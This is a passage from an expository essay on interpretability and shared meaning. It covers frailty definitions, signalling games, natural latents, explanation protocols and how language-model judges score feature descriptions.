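The first symmetry compares two routes to an answer. We can run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and let the user predict the output herself. If $P$ is the model, $P_h$ the mental model of user $h$ and $\tau$ the translation, the two routes must agree for every input:

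$$\tau(P(x)) = P_h(\tau(x)).$$

Nobody can check this for every input in a realistic case. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible values, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. That is about fifty orders of magnitude smaller than the number of atoms in the observable universe, not larger as Barbiero and colleagues write, but it is still too many to check. The second symmetry is meant to shrink the problem by compressing the input.

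Agreement between the routes doesn't show what the variables mean either, because consistently swapping their meanings can leave every answer unchanged, as in Putnam's permuted readings. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a model whose Latin-named concepts, *unum* and *nulla*, have the opposite meanings to their English counterparts, yet both routes still give the same result. To fix this, someone has to compare the model's concepts with the English ones and swap the Latin labels.

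The third symmetry concerns meaning. Barbiero and colleagues treat a concept as a set of words together with the set of objects they apply to. Translating "black" as "noir" is sound because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "un" isn't. The target meaning is therefore the word's extension, meaning the objects it applies to within the collection we are considering.

The result therefore depends on the collection. Of the 100 patients whom the two clinicians assessed earlier, 22 were frail on both the Fried and the Rockwood definitions and 47 on neither. If we consider only these 69 patients, the two definitions agree, so translating one clinician's "frail" as the other's is sound. Among all 100 patients, 30 are frail on the Fried definition and 45 on the Rockwood definition, so the translation fails.

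Barbiero and colleagues also respond to the view that interpretability can have no universal mathematical definition because it varies with the user and the task. They argue that three of their symmetries refer to the user, so one definition can apply to everyone even though different models satisfy it for different people. That is a fair reply, since "within reach" has one definition although tall people can reach more. But a universal definition of interpretability does not give any explanation a canonical meaning.

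The fourth symmetry illustrates this. A student who can reason only about linear models will not understand one that includes the square of a concept, but a researcher may. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, gives less weight to what one person can do at the moment. He holds that grasping a model is not purely subjective, and that people should be able to teach this grasp, acquire it and verify it in each other. On that view, it matters that the student could learn about squares. But Räz is concerned with the function from inputs to outputs, and a student could grasp it perfectly while misunderstanding the name of an input.

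Barbiero and colleagues say that concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and then use only those to reach an answer, satisfy the third symmetry by construction. Marconato and colleagues are less confident, because the labels usually come from someone other than the user and don't prevent leakage. The difference matters because the 2026 account of alignment also starts from labels. It updates the model's parameters $\theta$ on a set of labels $c$ by Bayes' rule,

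$$P(\theta \mid c) \propto P(c \mid \theta)\,P(\theta),$$

and calls $c$ the "ground-truth concepts". If the labels come from the clinician who uses Fried, the model learns Fried's concept, whoever later reads its explanations.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) avoids the uncertainty by defining interpretability for a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary and a rule that assigns a meaning to each symbol. The user's limits also matter, because a rule with a thousand conditions can be well defined but too long for a human to follow. This definition works when we know how the user assigns meanings, but the hospital doesn't know how the daughter does, which was the original problem.

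### Information that an explainee can use

Other definitions measure how much an explanation helps someone predict. Claude Shannon's information theory defines the information that one thing carries about another regardless of who receives it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that under this definition an enemy's encrypted messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, even if nobody can decrypt them.

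They replace Shannon's ideal observer with one who can use only a certain set of prediction rules, $\mathcal{V}$. A rule $f$ takes an observation $x$ and gives a probability to each possible outcome $y$. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any of her rules can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right].$$

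The usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers this uncertainty, compared with the best that her rules can do without it.

Suppose an explanation lists two yes-or-no findings, each equally likely to be present or absent, and the model predicts high risk when exactly one is present. An explainee who can combine the findings can work out the prediction, and so gains the full one bit of information about it. An explainee who can consider only one finding at a time learns nothing about the prediction, because each finding on its own leaves the odds of high risk at 50–50.

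Processing can create usable information, although it can't create Shannon information. Decrypting a message makes it more useful to a person without adding anything that the encrypted text lacked. Similarly, an explanation can help someone even if it contains nothing that wasn't already in the model. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may also contain a lot of information in a form too complicated for the observer to use.

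Here researchers can choose any outcome $Y$ as the target. If $Y$ is the model's output, a good score means the explanation helps people predict that output. If $Y$ is a frailty diagnosis under Fried's public definition, the same formula measures how much the explanation reveals about frailty as Fried defines it.

But usable information is calculated using the best rule available to an explainee, so it doesn't measure how she actually reads the explanation. Suppose a model's decision always depends on either the left or the right half of an X-ray, equally often, and a heatmap marks the important half in red. One reader understands this and puts 90% probability on the red half. Her average surprise falls from 1 bit to 0.15, a gain of 0.85 bits. Another reader thinks red marks the unimportant half and puts 90% on the other half. His average surprise rises from 1 bit to 3.32, a loss of 2.32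 bits.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains both rules, the usable information is 0.85 bits for both readers, because the formula selects the first reader's rule. We could try to include only the second reader's rule, but Xu and colleagues require that an observer can always ignore what she sees, so the formula would then give zero. Since the score can never be negative, a reader whom the heatmap misleads every time gets the same score as one who learned nothing from it.

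*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases. It is negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring its input, but it also uses the best rule in the set. To measure received meaning, we would have to record the probabilities each reader gives and use those in the formula.

### Telling people what they don't know

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, take account of what the explainee already knows. They represent her understanding of a case by a summary $u$, such as a rough prediction of her own. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction and $e$ the explanation, the value of the explanation to her is

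$$I(e; \hat{y} \mid u),$$

the information that $e$ adds about $\hat{y}$ for someone who already has $u$. The best explanation is the one that maximises this quantity within a set of allowed explanations.

Suppose a model scores a patient's risk of readmission as $3a + 2b + c$, where $a$ reflects the number of medicines, $b$ age and $c$ walking speed, and the three are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. A ward doctor already knows $a$, the patient's daughter already knows $b$, and each can be told one more feature. The value of an explanation to either person is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(V_0/V_1)$, where $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the variances of the score given what that person knows before and after the explanation.

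| Explainee | Already knows | Variance left | Best feature to add | Variance after | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward doctor | Medicines | 5 | Age | 1 | 1.16 bits |
| Daughter | Age | 10 | Medicines | 1 | 1.66 bits |

The doctor and the daughter should receive different explanations, but the measure doesn't account for how they might understand the same explanation differently. It personalises the selection of facts and relies on the assumption that each person reads a fact correctly. If the hospital replaced the word "age" with "income" on every screen and kept the numbers, the scores would stay the same.

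The method also needs the explainee to supply her summary for many cases, so that an algorithm can learn which features add most to it. Jung and Nardelli illustrated the method by predicting the brightness of a pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from nearby pixels. They assumed that a user with some experience of images would use the average brightness of the neighbouring pixels as her summary, rather than asking people for their summaries.

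The measure doesn't consider whether an explanation uses concepts the explainee has, as the grip-strength example shows. Suppose a model predicts recovery as $3x + y$, which equals $2s + d$, and B already knows the total, $s$. We can tell her either the difference between the hands, $d$, or the grip of the right hand. Either lets her calculate the prediction exactly, so the measure rates them equally, but only the difference is among her concepts. Jung and Nardelli leave the choice of concepts to whoever chooses the set of allowed explanations, so a developer who wanted B to understand would have to know her vocabulary before choosing that set.

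## Can people with different concepts arrive at a shared meaning?

People who deal with each other repeatedly don't need to know each other's vocabulary in advance, because they can settle what their words mean as they go. There are several models of how people or machines with different concepts can arrive at a shared meaning. We can also use them to ask whether two people who agree about a meaning could both be wrong.

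### Two states and two signals

Lewis described the simplest case, the signalling game, in *Convention* (1969). Suppose a nurse knows which patients can walk to the X-ray department, and a porter has to decide whether to bring a wheelchair. The nurse can put a red or a blue magnet on each patient's door. Both want the porter to bring a wheelchair only when the patient needs one, but they have never discussed what the colours mean.

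The nurse has four possible strategies, since she can use either colour for each kind of patient. The porter also has four, which makes 16 combinations. If half the patients need a wheelchair, the pair gets the following share of patients right.

| | Porter brings a wheelchair for red only | Porter brings a wheelchair for blue only | Porter ignores the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse uses red for patients who need a wheelchair | 100% | 0% | 50% |
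| Nurse uses blue for patients who need a wheelchair | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Nurse always uses the same colour | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two combinations work perfectly, and neither is better. Lewis defines a convention roughly as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, although a different one would have served them just as well. The meaning of "red" can therefore be both shared and arbitrary.

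In some stable arrangements, the colours have no meaning. Suppose 90% of patients can walk, the nurse always uses red, and the porter never brings a wheelchair. The porter would be right for 90% of patients, and the result wouldn't improve if only one of them changed strategy.

*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) simulated how a pair might reach a convention by inference. Suppose the porter initially thinks each colour is equally likely to mean "wheelchair" or "can walk". The nurse puts a red magnet on the door of a patient who needs a wheelchair, and the porter happens to bring one. Both then learn that he chose correctly. We assume the nurse picks the right colour if her colours have different meanings, and picks at random if they have the same meaning.

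| What red and blue might mean to the nurse | Chance that she would have used red | Porter's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Red "wheelchair", blue "can walk" | 1 | 50% |
| Both "wheelchair" | 1/2 | 25% |
| Both "can walk" | 1/2 | 25% |
| Red "can walk", blue "wheelchair" | 0 | 0% |

The porter is now 75% confident that red means "wheelchair". He is also 75% confident that blue means "can walk", although he has never seen a blue magnet. Hawkins and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated pairs for 30 rounds each, and the pairs became more accurate as they settled on stable meanings. The meanings they settled on depended on chance choices in the early rounds.

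Agreement determines what a red magnet means on this ward, so a porter from a hospital with the opposite convention would misread it. But a red magnet can still be wrong, because the nurse may mix up two patients. The game also assumes that she can tell who needs a wheelchair. If she were instead going by who had arrived by ambulance, she and the porter could agree completely on what red means and still send wheelchairs to the wrong rooms.

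### Addressees and overhearers

People rarely start with signals as meaningless as the magnets. Clark and Brennan (1991) point out in *Grounding in communication* that people can't begin to coordinate on content without a great deal of shared information. Psychologists therefore study how people who share a language find names for things that have no name in it, usually abstract figures.

In some experiments, one person describes a figure so that a partner can pick it out from several. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, found that partners correct, expand or replace a description until both accept it. A speaker may begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and need only "martini" a few rounds later. When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) replaced the listener after six rounds with someone who hadn't taken part, speakers went back to longer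 descriptions.

Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers*, tested whether hearing a conversation is enough to understand it. One person told another how to arrange 12 unusual figures while a third tried to arrange them by listening. All three began as strangers. The addressees were more accurate than the overhearers, even when the overhearers heard every word. An addressee who was unsure could ask "The one with the arm sticking out?", but an overhearer had to rely on somebody else asking. Overhearers who missed the first two rounds did worse than those who listened from the start.

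The pairs' names are less arbitrary than the magnets, however. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues showed 60 people written exchanges from other people's games and asked which of 12 figures the players meant. These readers were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. In a follow-up experiment, descriptions from the last round were somewhat harder to interpret than those from the first. Outsiders did much better with descriptions that resembled those of other pairs, so it helps if a name draws on associations many people share.

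An outsider who picks the wrong figure is mistaken about what the pair meant, because the pair's use of "martini" sets the target meaning, even though the figure isn't a martini glass and someone else may think it looks more like a lampshade. But the partners' agreement may be rough. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, say that people in conversation aim for the mutual belief that they have understood each other "well enough for current purposes". Two people can meet that standard when choosing among 12 figures and still disagree about a thirteenth.

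Readers of the hospital's screen are worse off than Schober and Clark's overhearers, because these readers see "frail" without hearing any of the conversations in which developers and clinicians settled on the word.

### From one partner to a community

If people learned meanings only for particular partners, they would have to start again with every stranger. If they learned a single set of meanings for everyone, speakers wouldn't need longer descriptions when their partner changed. Hawkins and colleagues combine the two in a hierarchical model. A person has beliefs about what each partner $k$ means by their words, $\phi_k$, and about the meanings common in the community, $\Theta$. After an interaction with that partner produces evidence $D_k$, the person updates both:

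$$P(\phi_k, \Theta \mid D_k) \propto P(D_k \mid \phi_k)\,P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)\,P(\Theta).$$

The first term on the right measures how well a set of meanings explains what the partner said and did. The second gives higher probability to meanings that are common in the community, and the third represents the person's earlier beliefs about the community.

Suppose a new doctor believes that 90% of her colleagues use one definition of "frail" and 10% use another, but thinks the majority definition is equally likely to be Fried or Rockwood. She learns that her first colleague uses Fried. She is now 90% sure that Fried is the majority definition, so the chance that the next colleague uses it is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If the second colleague also uses Fried, the chance for the third rises to 0.89. If the second uses Rockwood, the chance for the third falls back to 0.5, so she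 can't predict which definition the third will use even though she knows what the first two mean.

Hawkins and colleagues tested the model on 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played 16 rounds with each of the other three, describing the same four figures. The researchers compared the results with simulations in which players learned separately for each partner or treated all partners alike.

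| | Descriptions lengthen with a new partner | First descriptions get shorter from partner to partner |
|---|---|---|
| Same meanings for everyone | No | Yes |
| Separate meanings for each partner | Yes | No |
| Hierarchical model | Yes | Yes |
| People in the experiment | Yes | Yes |

Members of a group also began to use more of the same words for a figure, including members who weren't playing together at the time. Two descriptions counted as matching if they shared even one word, apart from words such as "the", but stricter measures gave similar results. The simulation that treated all partners alike also predicted that agreement between partners would drop after the first change of partner. People showed no significant drop, though a small one would have been hard to detect with 23 groups.

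After each round, the game showed both players which figure the speaker had meant and which one the listener had chosen. The doctor and the patient's daughter have no such feedback, and may discover a misunderstanding only when the handrail arrives. Even regular feedback leaves room for doubt. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (Achille and Soatto, 2022) gives the example of a set of photographs labelled "kitchen" that could equally be examples of "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". The paper concludes that an outside observer can't in general know in finite time that a learner has grasped a concept, and so has to keep checking.

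In the hierarchical model, the new doctor can be wrong about what one colleague means or what most colleagues mean, but there is no standard by which all of the colleagues could be wrong. If everyone in the hospital came to use "frail" for patients who had arrived by ambulance, a newcomer who picked this up would, by the model's standard, have learned the word correctly. An externalist such as Burge could still object that the staff belong to a wider medical community whose usage they have misunderstood.

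### A stable point between two conceptual spaces

In the figure games, the players see the same objects and only need names for them. Warglien and Gärdenfors (2013), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, consider people who represent things differently. A person's conceptual space has dimensions such as hue and brightness, and two things are close together in it if that person finds them similar. Warglien and Gärdenfors treat a concept as a convex region of the space, so if two shades count as green, every shade between them does too.

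Communication leads each person to adjust their meaning in response to the other's. Let $x$ describe what both people currently mean and $F(x)$ what they will mean after the next exchange. They have reached a shared meaning $x^*$ if neither has any reason to adjust again:

$$F(x^*) = x^*.$$

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such point exists if $F$ is continuous and the set of possible meanings is convex, bounded and closed. Continuity means that small changes in what people mean never cause sudden jumps, and a closed set is one that includes its own boundary.

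Suppose the doctor measures frailty by the Rockwood index, from 0 to 1, while the daughter rates unsteadiness from 0 to 10. The doctor starts to call people frail at $c$ on her scale and the daughter at $d$ on hers. When they talk, the daughter moves her threshold to $3 + 5c$, and the doctor then moves hers to $0.15 + 0.05d$. If the doctor starts at 0.25, the daughter moves to 4.25, then the doctor to about 0.36, then the daughter to about 4.8. The thresholds approach $c = 0.4$ and $d = 5$, where neither would move again.

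This agreement has made the doctor's use of "frail" worse by her hospital's standard. The 83-year-old patient has an index of 0.30, so she is frail at the original threshold of 0.25 but not at the new one of 0.4. If the doctor had kept her original threshold, they would have settled at $c = 0.25$ and $d = 4.25$ instead. The theorem applies in both cases, so it doesn't determine whose concept should change.

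A stable point also doesn't ensure that both people apply the word to the same patients. A patient who scores 6 for unsteadiness but 0.2 on the index would be frail to the daughter but not to the doctor. In the model, neither would have a reason to change unless this disagreement affected how they adjusted.

The theorem's conditions can also fail. Suppose each conversation about "teal" moves two people's idea of it ten degrees around the colour circle. If they consider only pure hues, they will never find a stable meaning. The theorem doesn't apply here because the circle isn't convex, since the straight line between two hues passes through duller colours. If we include those colours, we get a disc, and the theorem applies. But the only stable point is the grey at the centre, which the two people would never reach because their idea of teal would keep going round. The theorem guarantees only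 that a stable meaning exists, and people may not reach it or want it.

### Natural latents

Two people who have never spoken might still have concepts that match, because they have learned about the same world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a match is guaranteed. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is one that a model infers without observing it directly. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

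- **Mediation:** Once we know $\Lambda$, $X_1$ gives us no further information about $X_2$. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy:** We can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. We can estimate it accurately from any one of several well-separated regions of the gas. Once we know it, the exact state of the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about the molecules in another.

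The theorem assumes that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, it must then be a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of Alice's. This is because everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common must pass through Bob's latent, and Alice's latent is part of what they have in common.

Suppose two reports on a patient each record whether she has a pacemaker and which nurse was on duty, and the hospital assigns nurses at random. Alice's variable is whether the patient has a pacemaker. Bob's is that fact plus the name of the nurse in the first report. Both satisfy mediation, but only Alice's satisfies redundancy, since the second report doesn't name the first nurse. We can therefore work out Alice's variable from Bob's, but not the reverse. If both variables were natural latents, we could translate in both directions.

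Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition on Alice's variable would guarantee a translation. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because it trivially satisfies mediation, or he could use $X_2$. To cover every case, Alice must choose a variable that we can work out from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Unless the coin is close to fair, the second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails had the majority in the first. After seeing the second batch, the average remaining uncertainty about the first majority is 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

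It is unclear how many everyday concepts come this close. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks seem to develop similar representations. This suggests that concepts often converge, but it doesn't measure mediation or redundancy for any particular concept. They also say that some sets of observations have no natural latent, not even an approximate one.

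Frailty probably fails the first condition, mediation. Suppose clinicians examine every patient twice, a week apart, and either examination alone nearly always shows whether the patient is frail on the Fried definition. Redundancy then approximately holds. But if half the frail patients have a weak grip both times and the other half have one neither time, the chance of a weak grip twice is 50% among frail patients. Mediation would require the two results to be independent among frail patients, which would make that chance 25%.

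A detailed profile of the patient's strength, speed and illnesses might meet both conditions better. If both clinicians' models contained such a profile, each could work out which patients the other would call frail. They would still use the word for different patients, because the theorem establishes only that a translation exists, not that people will use the same names.

Natural latents offer a more precise version of Lewis's idea that some properties are better candidates for meaning than others. But the theorem requires only that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and those predictions may be false. If they had both learned from records in which a faulty scanner reported pacemakers that didn't exist, "has a pacemaker" could translate perfectly between them and still be wrong about many patients.

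### Concepts that vanish in the listener's space

In *Interpretation as Linear Transformation*, Amornbunchornvej (2025) mainly studies how translation fails. He gives each person a "value space" whose dimensions represent what that person notices and cares about. A concept is a vector in that space, and a matrix $T$ turns the speaker's vector into the listener's. If $T$ maps a concept to zero, the concept lies in the null space of $T$, and the listener receives nothing.

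Suppose the doctor's dimensions are weak grip, slow walking and number of medicines, while the daughter's are unsteadiness and tiredness. The daughter connects grip with unsteadiness, and slow walking with both of her dimensions, but she connects medicines with neither. If the doctor's concept of frailty is $(1, 1, 3)$, the daughter receives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

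She would receive the same vector if the doctor's concept were $(1, 1, 0)$, which has nothing to do with medicines. A concept about only medicines, $(0, 0, 1)$, would disappear completely. Some loss is unavoidable when the speaker's space has more dimensions than the listener's, because the dimension of the null space is at least the difference between the two.

Partial loss is harder to notice than complete loss. A daughter who received nothing might ask what the doctor meant, but one who received $(2, 1)$ has a concept that makes sense to her and no reason to ask. Amornbunchornvej's consistency conditions could reveal the loss, because they require that the speaker can approximately recover the original concept from the listener's interpretation. The doctor would know what was missing if the daughter explained "frail" in her own words and never mentioned medicines, but not if she only repeated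 the word.

The assumption that interpretation is linear is a strong one. Amornbunchornvej defends it as a first approximation, since any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range. But that approximation can miss a listener's response to a concept. If the response to a dimension of size $x$ is $x^2$, the slope at zero is zero, so the linear version predicts no response, even though the listener would barely notice a small amount but respond strongly to a large one. A listener can also learn, so the daughter may have a third dimension once the doctor has explained why medicines matter.

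In this model, communication succeeds when it preserves the speaker's concept, so the target is the meaning the speaker intended. Amornbunchornvej says that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a person's value space, not from how well it matches the outside world. If the doctor wrongly believed that frailty was contagious and the daughter came to believe it too, the transmission would be perfect under this model.

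### Ratify, refute or revise

In *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) look for signs of understanding in how agents respond to each other. Their protocol, PXP, covers exchanges between two agents, such as a person and a machine-learning system. Each message contains a case, a prediction, an explanation and a tag. After the opening message, the tag shows whether the sender ratifies, refutes or rejects what the other agent sent, revises its own view, or ends the session.

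Under the protocol, intelligibility is one-way if only one agent can make sense of the other's messages and two-way if both can. It is treated as something that emerges when the protocol runs. The protocol is meant to agree with six axioms, three for each direction. A machine's explanation is intelligible to a person if the person ratifies it, refutes it, or performs better because of it. The other three axioms apply the same conditions to a machine that receives a person's explanation.

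Refutation counts as a sign of understanding because people usually have to understand a claim to say what is wrong with it. In one example, a system explained that an X-ray didn't show Covid, partly because the probability of air-space opacification was low. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation omitted an opacity in the right upper lobe that was consistent with Covid. By the axioms, the explanation was intelligible to the radiologist, although it was wrong. If the radiologist had ignored it, the axioms would not have determined whether it was intelligible.

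But people can also ratify or refute something they have misunderstood, and Baskar and colleagues acknowledge that neither response necessarily shows intelligibility. When the hospital's screen labels the 83-year-old frail, the clinician who uses Fried refutes the explanation, while the colleague who uses Rockwood and the daughter, who thinks "frail" means unsteady, both ratify it. By the axioms, the explanation is intelligible to all three, even though each understands "frail" differently.

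PXP assumes that agents already agree on when two predictions match and when two explanations agree, so it doesn't explain how they come to share a meaning. Baskar and colleagues say that communication would become much more complex without this assumption. They suggest that agents who explain themselves in logic could compare their rules formally. This would distinguish "high risk if frail" from "high risk if over 80", but if two agents both wrote "high risk if frail" and defined "frail" differently, the comparison would miss the difference unless it included their definitions.

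The protocol does separate agreement from correctness for predictions. It includes an oracle, an agent whose predictions are always right, and every other agent must make its predictions consistent with any it receives from the oracle. But where another agent would give an explanation, the oracle sends only a symbol that identifies it as the oracle. It could correct both clinicians if they wrongly predicted that a patient would recover, but it couldn't show either of them that they had misunderstood "frail".

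## What changes when the explainee is an AI agent?

PXP lets a machine receive explanations as well as give them, and researchers often use software explainees in place of people. Wang, Li and colleagues point out in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) that experiments with people take time, money and ethical approval. A program can answer the same questions thousands of times and read a second version of an explanation without remembering the first.

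Sometimes an AI agent is the real recipient of an explanation. A hospital's scheduling agent, for example, might read "high risk because the patient is frail" and book appointments. We then want to know what that agent will do. But if an agent stands in for a doctor or a patient's daughter, its score matters only if that person would have responded similarly.

### Recovering a classifier's decision

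Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat an explanation as a message. A classifier $C$ gives an input $x$ a label, and an explainer $E$ picks out a few words of the input. A "layperson" $L$, who may be a person or a machine, then tries to recover the label from those words. Over $N$ inputs, the communication success rate is the share of labels that $L$ recovers:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n)))\big],$$

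where the bracket is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. Treviso and Martins deliberately used a simple program as the machine layperson, because a more powerful one might succeed even with bad explanations.

A high rate doesn't show that the message would mean anything to a person. Suppose a classifier rates 50 of 100 patients as high risk, and every record includes a form containing the words "frail", "robust", "bed" and "chart". If the explainer and a machine layperson learn together, they can assign any meanings to these words. A doctor who hasn't seen the code would read them in their ordinary senses.

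| Word for high risk | Word for low risk | Labels the machine recovers | Labels the doctor recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| frail | robust | 100 | 100 |
| bed | chart | 100 | about 50 |
| robust | frail | 100 | 0 |

All three codes work equally well for the machines, as either colour of magnet did for the nurse and the porter.

Treviso and Martins tried to prevent such private codes when they trained an explainer and a layperson together. They banned very common words such as "the", and they often hid the classifier's label from the explainer during training. These measures make a private code harder to learn but still possible, since "bed" isn't banned and an explainer can often guess the label from the record.

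They therefore tested the messages on people too. Two annotators read words from 200 film reviews and guessed whether the classifier had labelled each review positive or negative. For 200 sentence pairs, they read words from the first sentence and all of the second, then guessed which relation the classifier had assigned to the pair (for example, contradiction). The table gives the success rates for four explainers of the same classifier.

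| How the explainer chooses words | Reviews: machine | Reviews: people | Sentence pairs: machine | Sentence pairs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned jointly with the machine layperson | 98.5% | 96.75% | 93.5% | 58% |
| Erases the most attended word, then repeats | 94% | 89.25% | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Takes the words with the most attention | 93% | 89.25% | 76.5% | 72% |
| Takes the words the output is most sensitive to | 84.5% | 73.5% | 72.5% | 65.75% |

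Of the four explainers, people did best with the jointly trained one on film reviews and worst with it on sentence pairs, although the machine did best with it on both. A likely reason is that a word such as "wonderful" reveals a reviewer's opinion by itself, so even a code that two machines invent will probably use it in the ordinary way. No single word in a sentence shows that another sentence contradicts it, which leaves more room for a code that people can't read.

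Even a perfect rate among people wouldn't show that they share a meaning, since the daughter and both clinicians would all guess "high risk" from the word "frail".

### Predicting when a feature is active

Researchers also use language models to score descriptions of a network's neurons and features. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe what neurons in an older model responded to. GPT-4 then used each description to predict how active the neuron would be on every token, or piece of text, in a set of passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a current version, in which a model predicts activity on a scale from 1 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

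Suppose the hospital's variable has the following activity on four words, and a model predicts it from two rival descriptions.

| | "the" | "nurse" | "frail" | "ambulance" | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | |
| Predicted from "frailty" | 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Predicted from "arrival by ambulance" | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

This test can expose a wrong label, which comparing two models' outputs cannot do. It scores the meaning the model takes from the label against what the variable responds to. A person who understood "frailty" differently would make different predictions and could get a different score.

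The score is informative only if the model has used the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined tests from Neuronpedia, a public website about the features of language models. In these tests, a model reads a short text with some tokens marked and decides whether they fit a feature's description. When the feature was active in a text, the software had usually cut the text so that the strongest response was at the centre. Chen wrote a rule that answers yes whenever the central token is marked, without using the description. The rule averaged 97.9% accuracy across positive and negative examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models. The website hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. With randomly placed marks on the negative examples, the rule would still have scored 88%.

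Chen found no sign that the models used this shortcut, though very few examples could have revealed it. A better check is to swap the descriptions, so that a model must predict one feature's activity from another's description. On texts cut at random positions, one commercial model's correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013 after the swap, and an open model's fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both had evidently been using the descriptions. The study had no human judges, however, so it doesn't show whether people would have understood the descriptions the same way.

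### Do models judge as people do?

Recent comparisons with human annotators support the use of model judges. For *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), three graduate students decided which of three sets of texts matched the description of each of 100 features, and the paper's model judge passed a statistical test for replacing a human annotator. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a model each labelled 150 examples to test descriptions of experts, which are parts of a language model. The model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but 150 examples are too few to rule out a modest difference.

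Agreement between people is also a weak standard for judging a model when the people disagree for a reason. Suppose a model applies the Fried phenotype to the 100 patients whom both clinicians assessed. It agrees with the first clinician about all 100, with the Rockwood clinician about 69 and with the daughter about 89. That is an average of 86, whereas the three people agree with each other about only 76 on average. The model appears to represent the people better than they represent each other, but it is wrong about how the Rockwood clinician would classify 31 patients.

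Wang and colleagues found a clearer difference between people and models. They asked 38 people to identify the species of six irises with each of two kinds of explanation and with none. One kind listed how much each measurement had counted, and the other showed similar flowers. They also collected 38 sets of answers each from GPT-4o and a small Mistral model, both now old. Having an explanation significantly affected people's accuracy but not GPT-4o's. Every question included the average measurements of both species, so GPT-4o may have worked out the answer without the explanation. If it did, its accuracy can't show whether an explanation would help someone who needs one.

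GPT-4o also rated how understandable each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings differed sharply between conditions but hardly at all within them, while people's varied much more. Thirty-eight sets of answers from one model therefore resemble one person answering 38 times, and can't show how widely readers differ. Wang and colleagues concluded that such models weren't ready to replace human judges.

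It also matters which people serve as the standard. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used online workers to evaluate descriptions of neurons in image classifiers, and warns that non-experts often make mistakes and may favour simple descriptions over those requiring specialist knowledge. A model that imitated non-experts perfectly would have the same bias.

### New words for machines

Using a human word for a machine's concept can hide a difference in meaning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest inventing words instead. If researchers call a model's concept of a good answer "good$_M$", the unfamiliar name reminds them that it may not match their own. They also propose words that convey a human concept to a machine, in which case the machine is the explainee.

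*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching such words to Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word, initially gave it the numbers of an unrelated word, and trained Gemma on example requests and answers. Each request ended with "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word, and the answers all shared a trait, such as being one sentence long. Training changed only the new word's numbers.

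To see how well Gemma had learned a word, they measured how much of the gap between its usual answers and the training examples the word closed:

$$\frac{\text{result with the word} - \text{usual result}}{\text{training examples} - \text{usual result}}.$$

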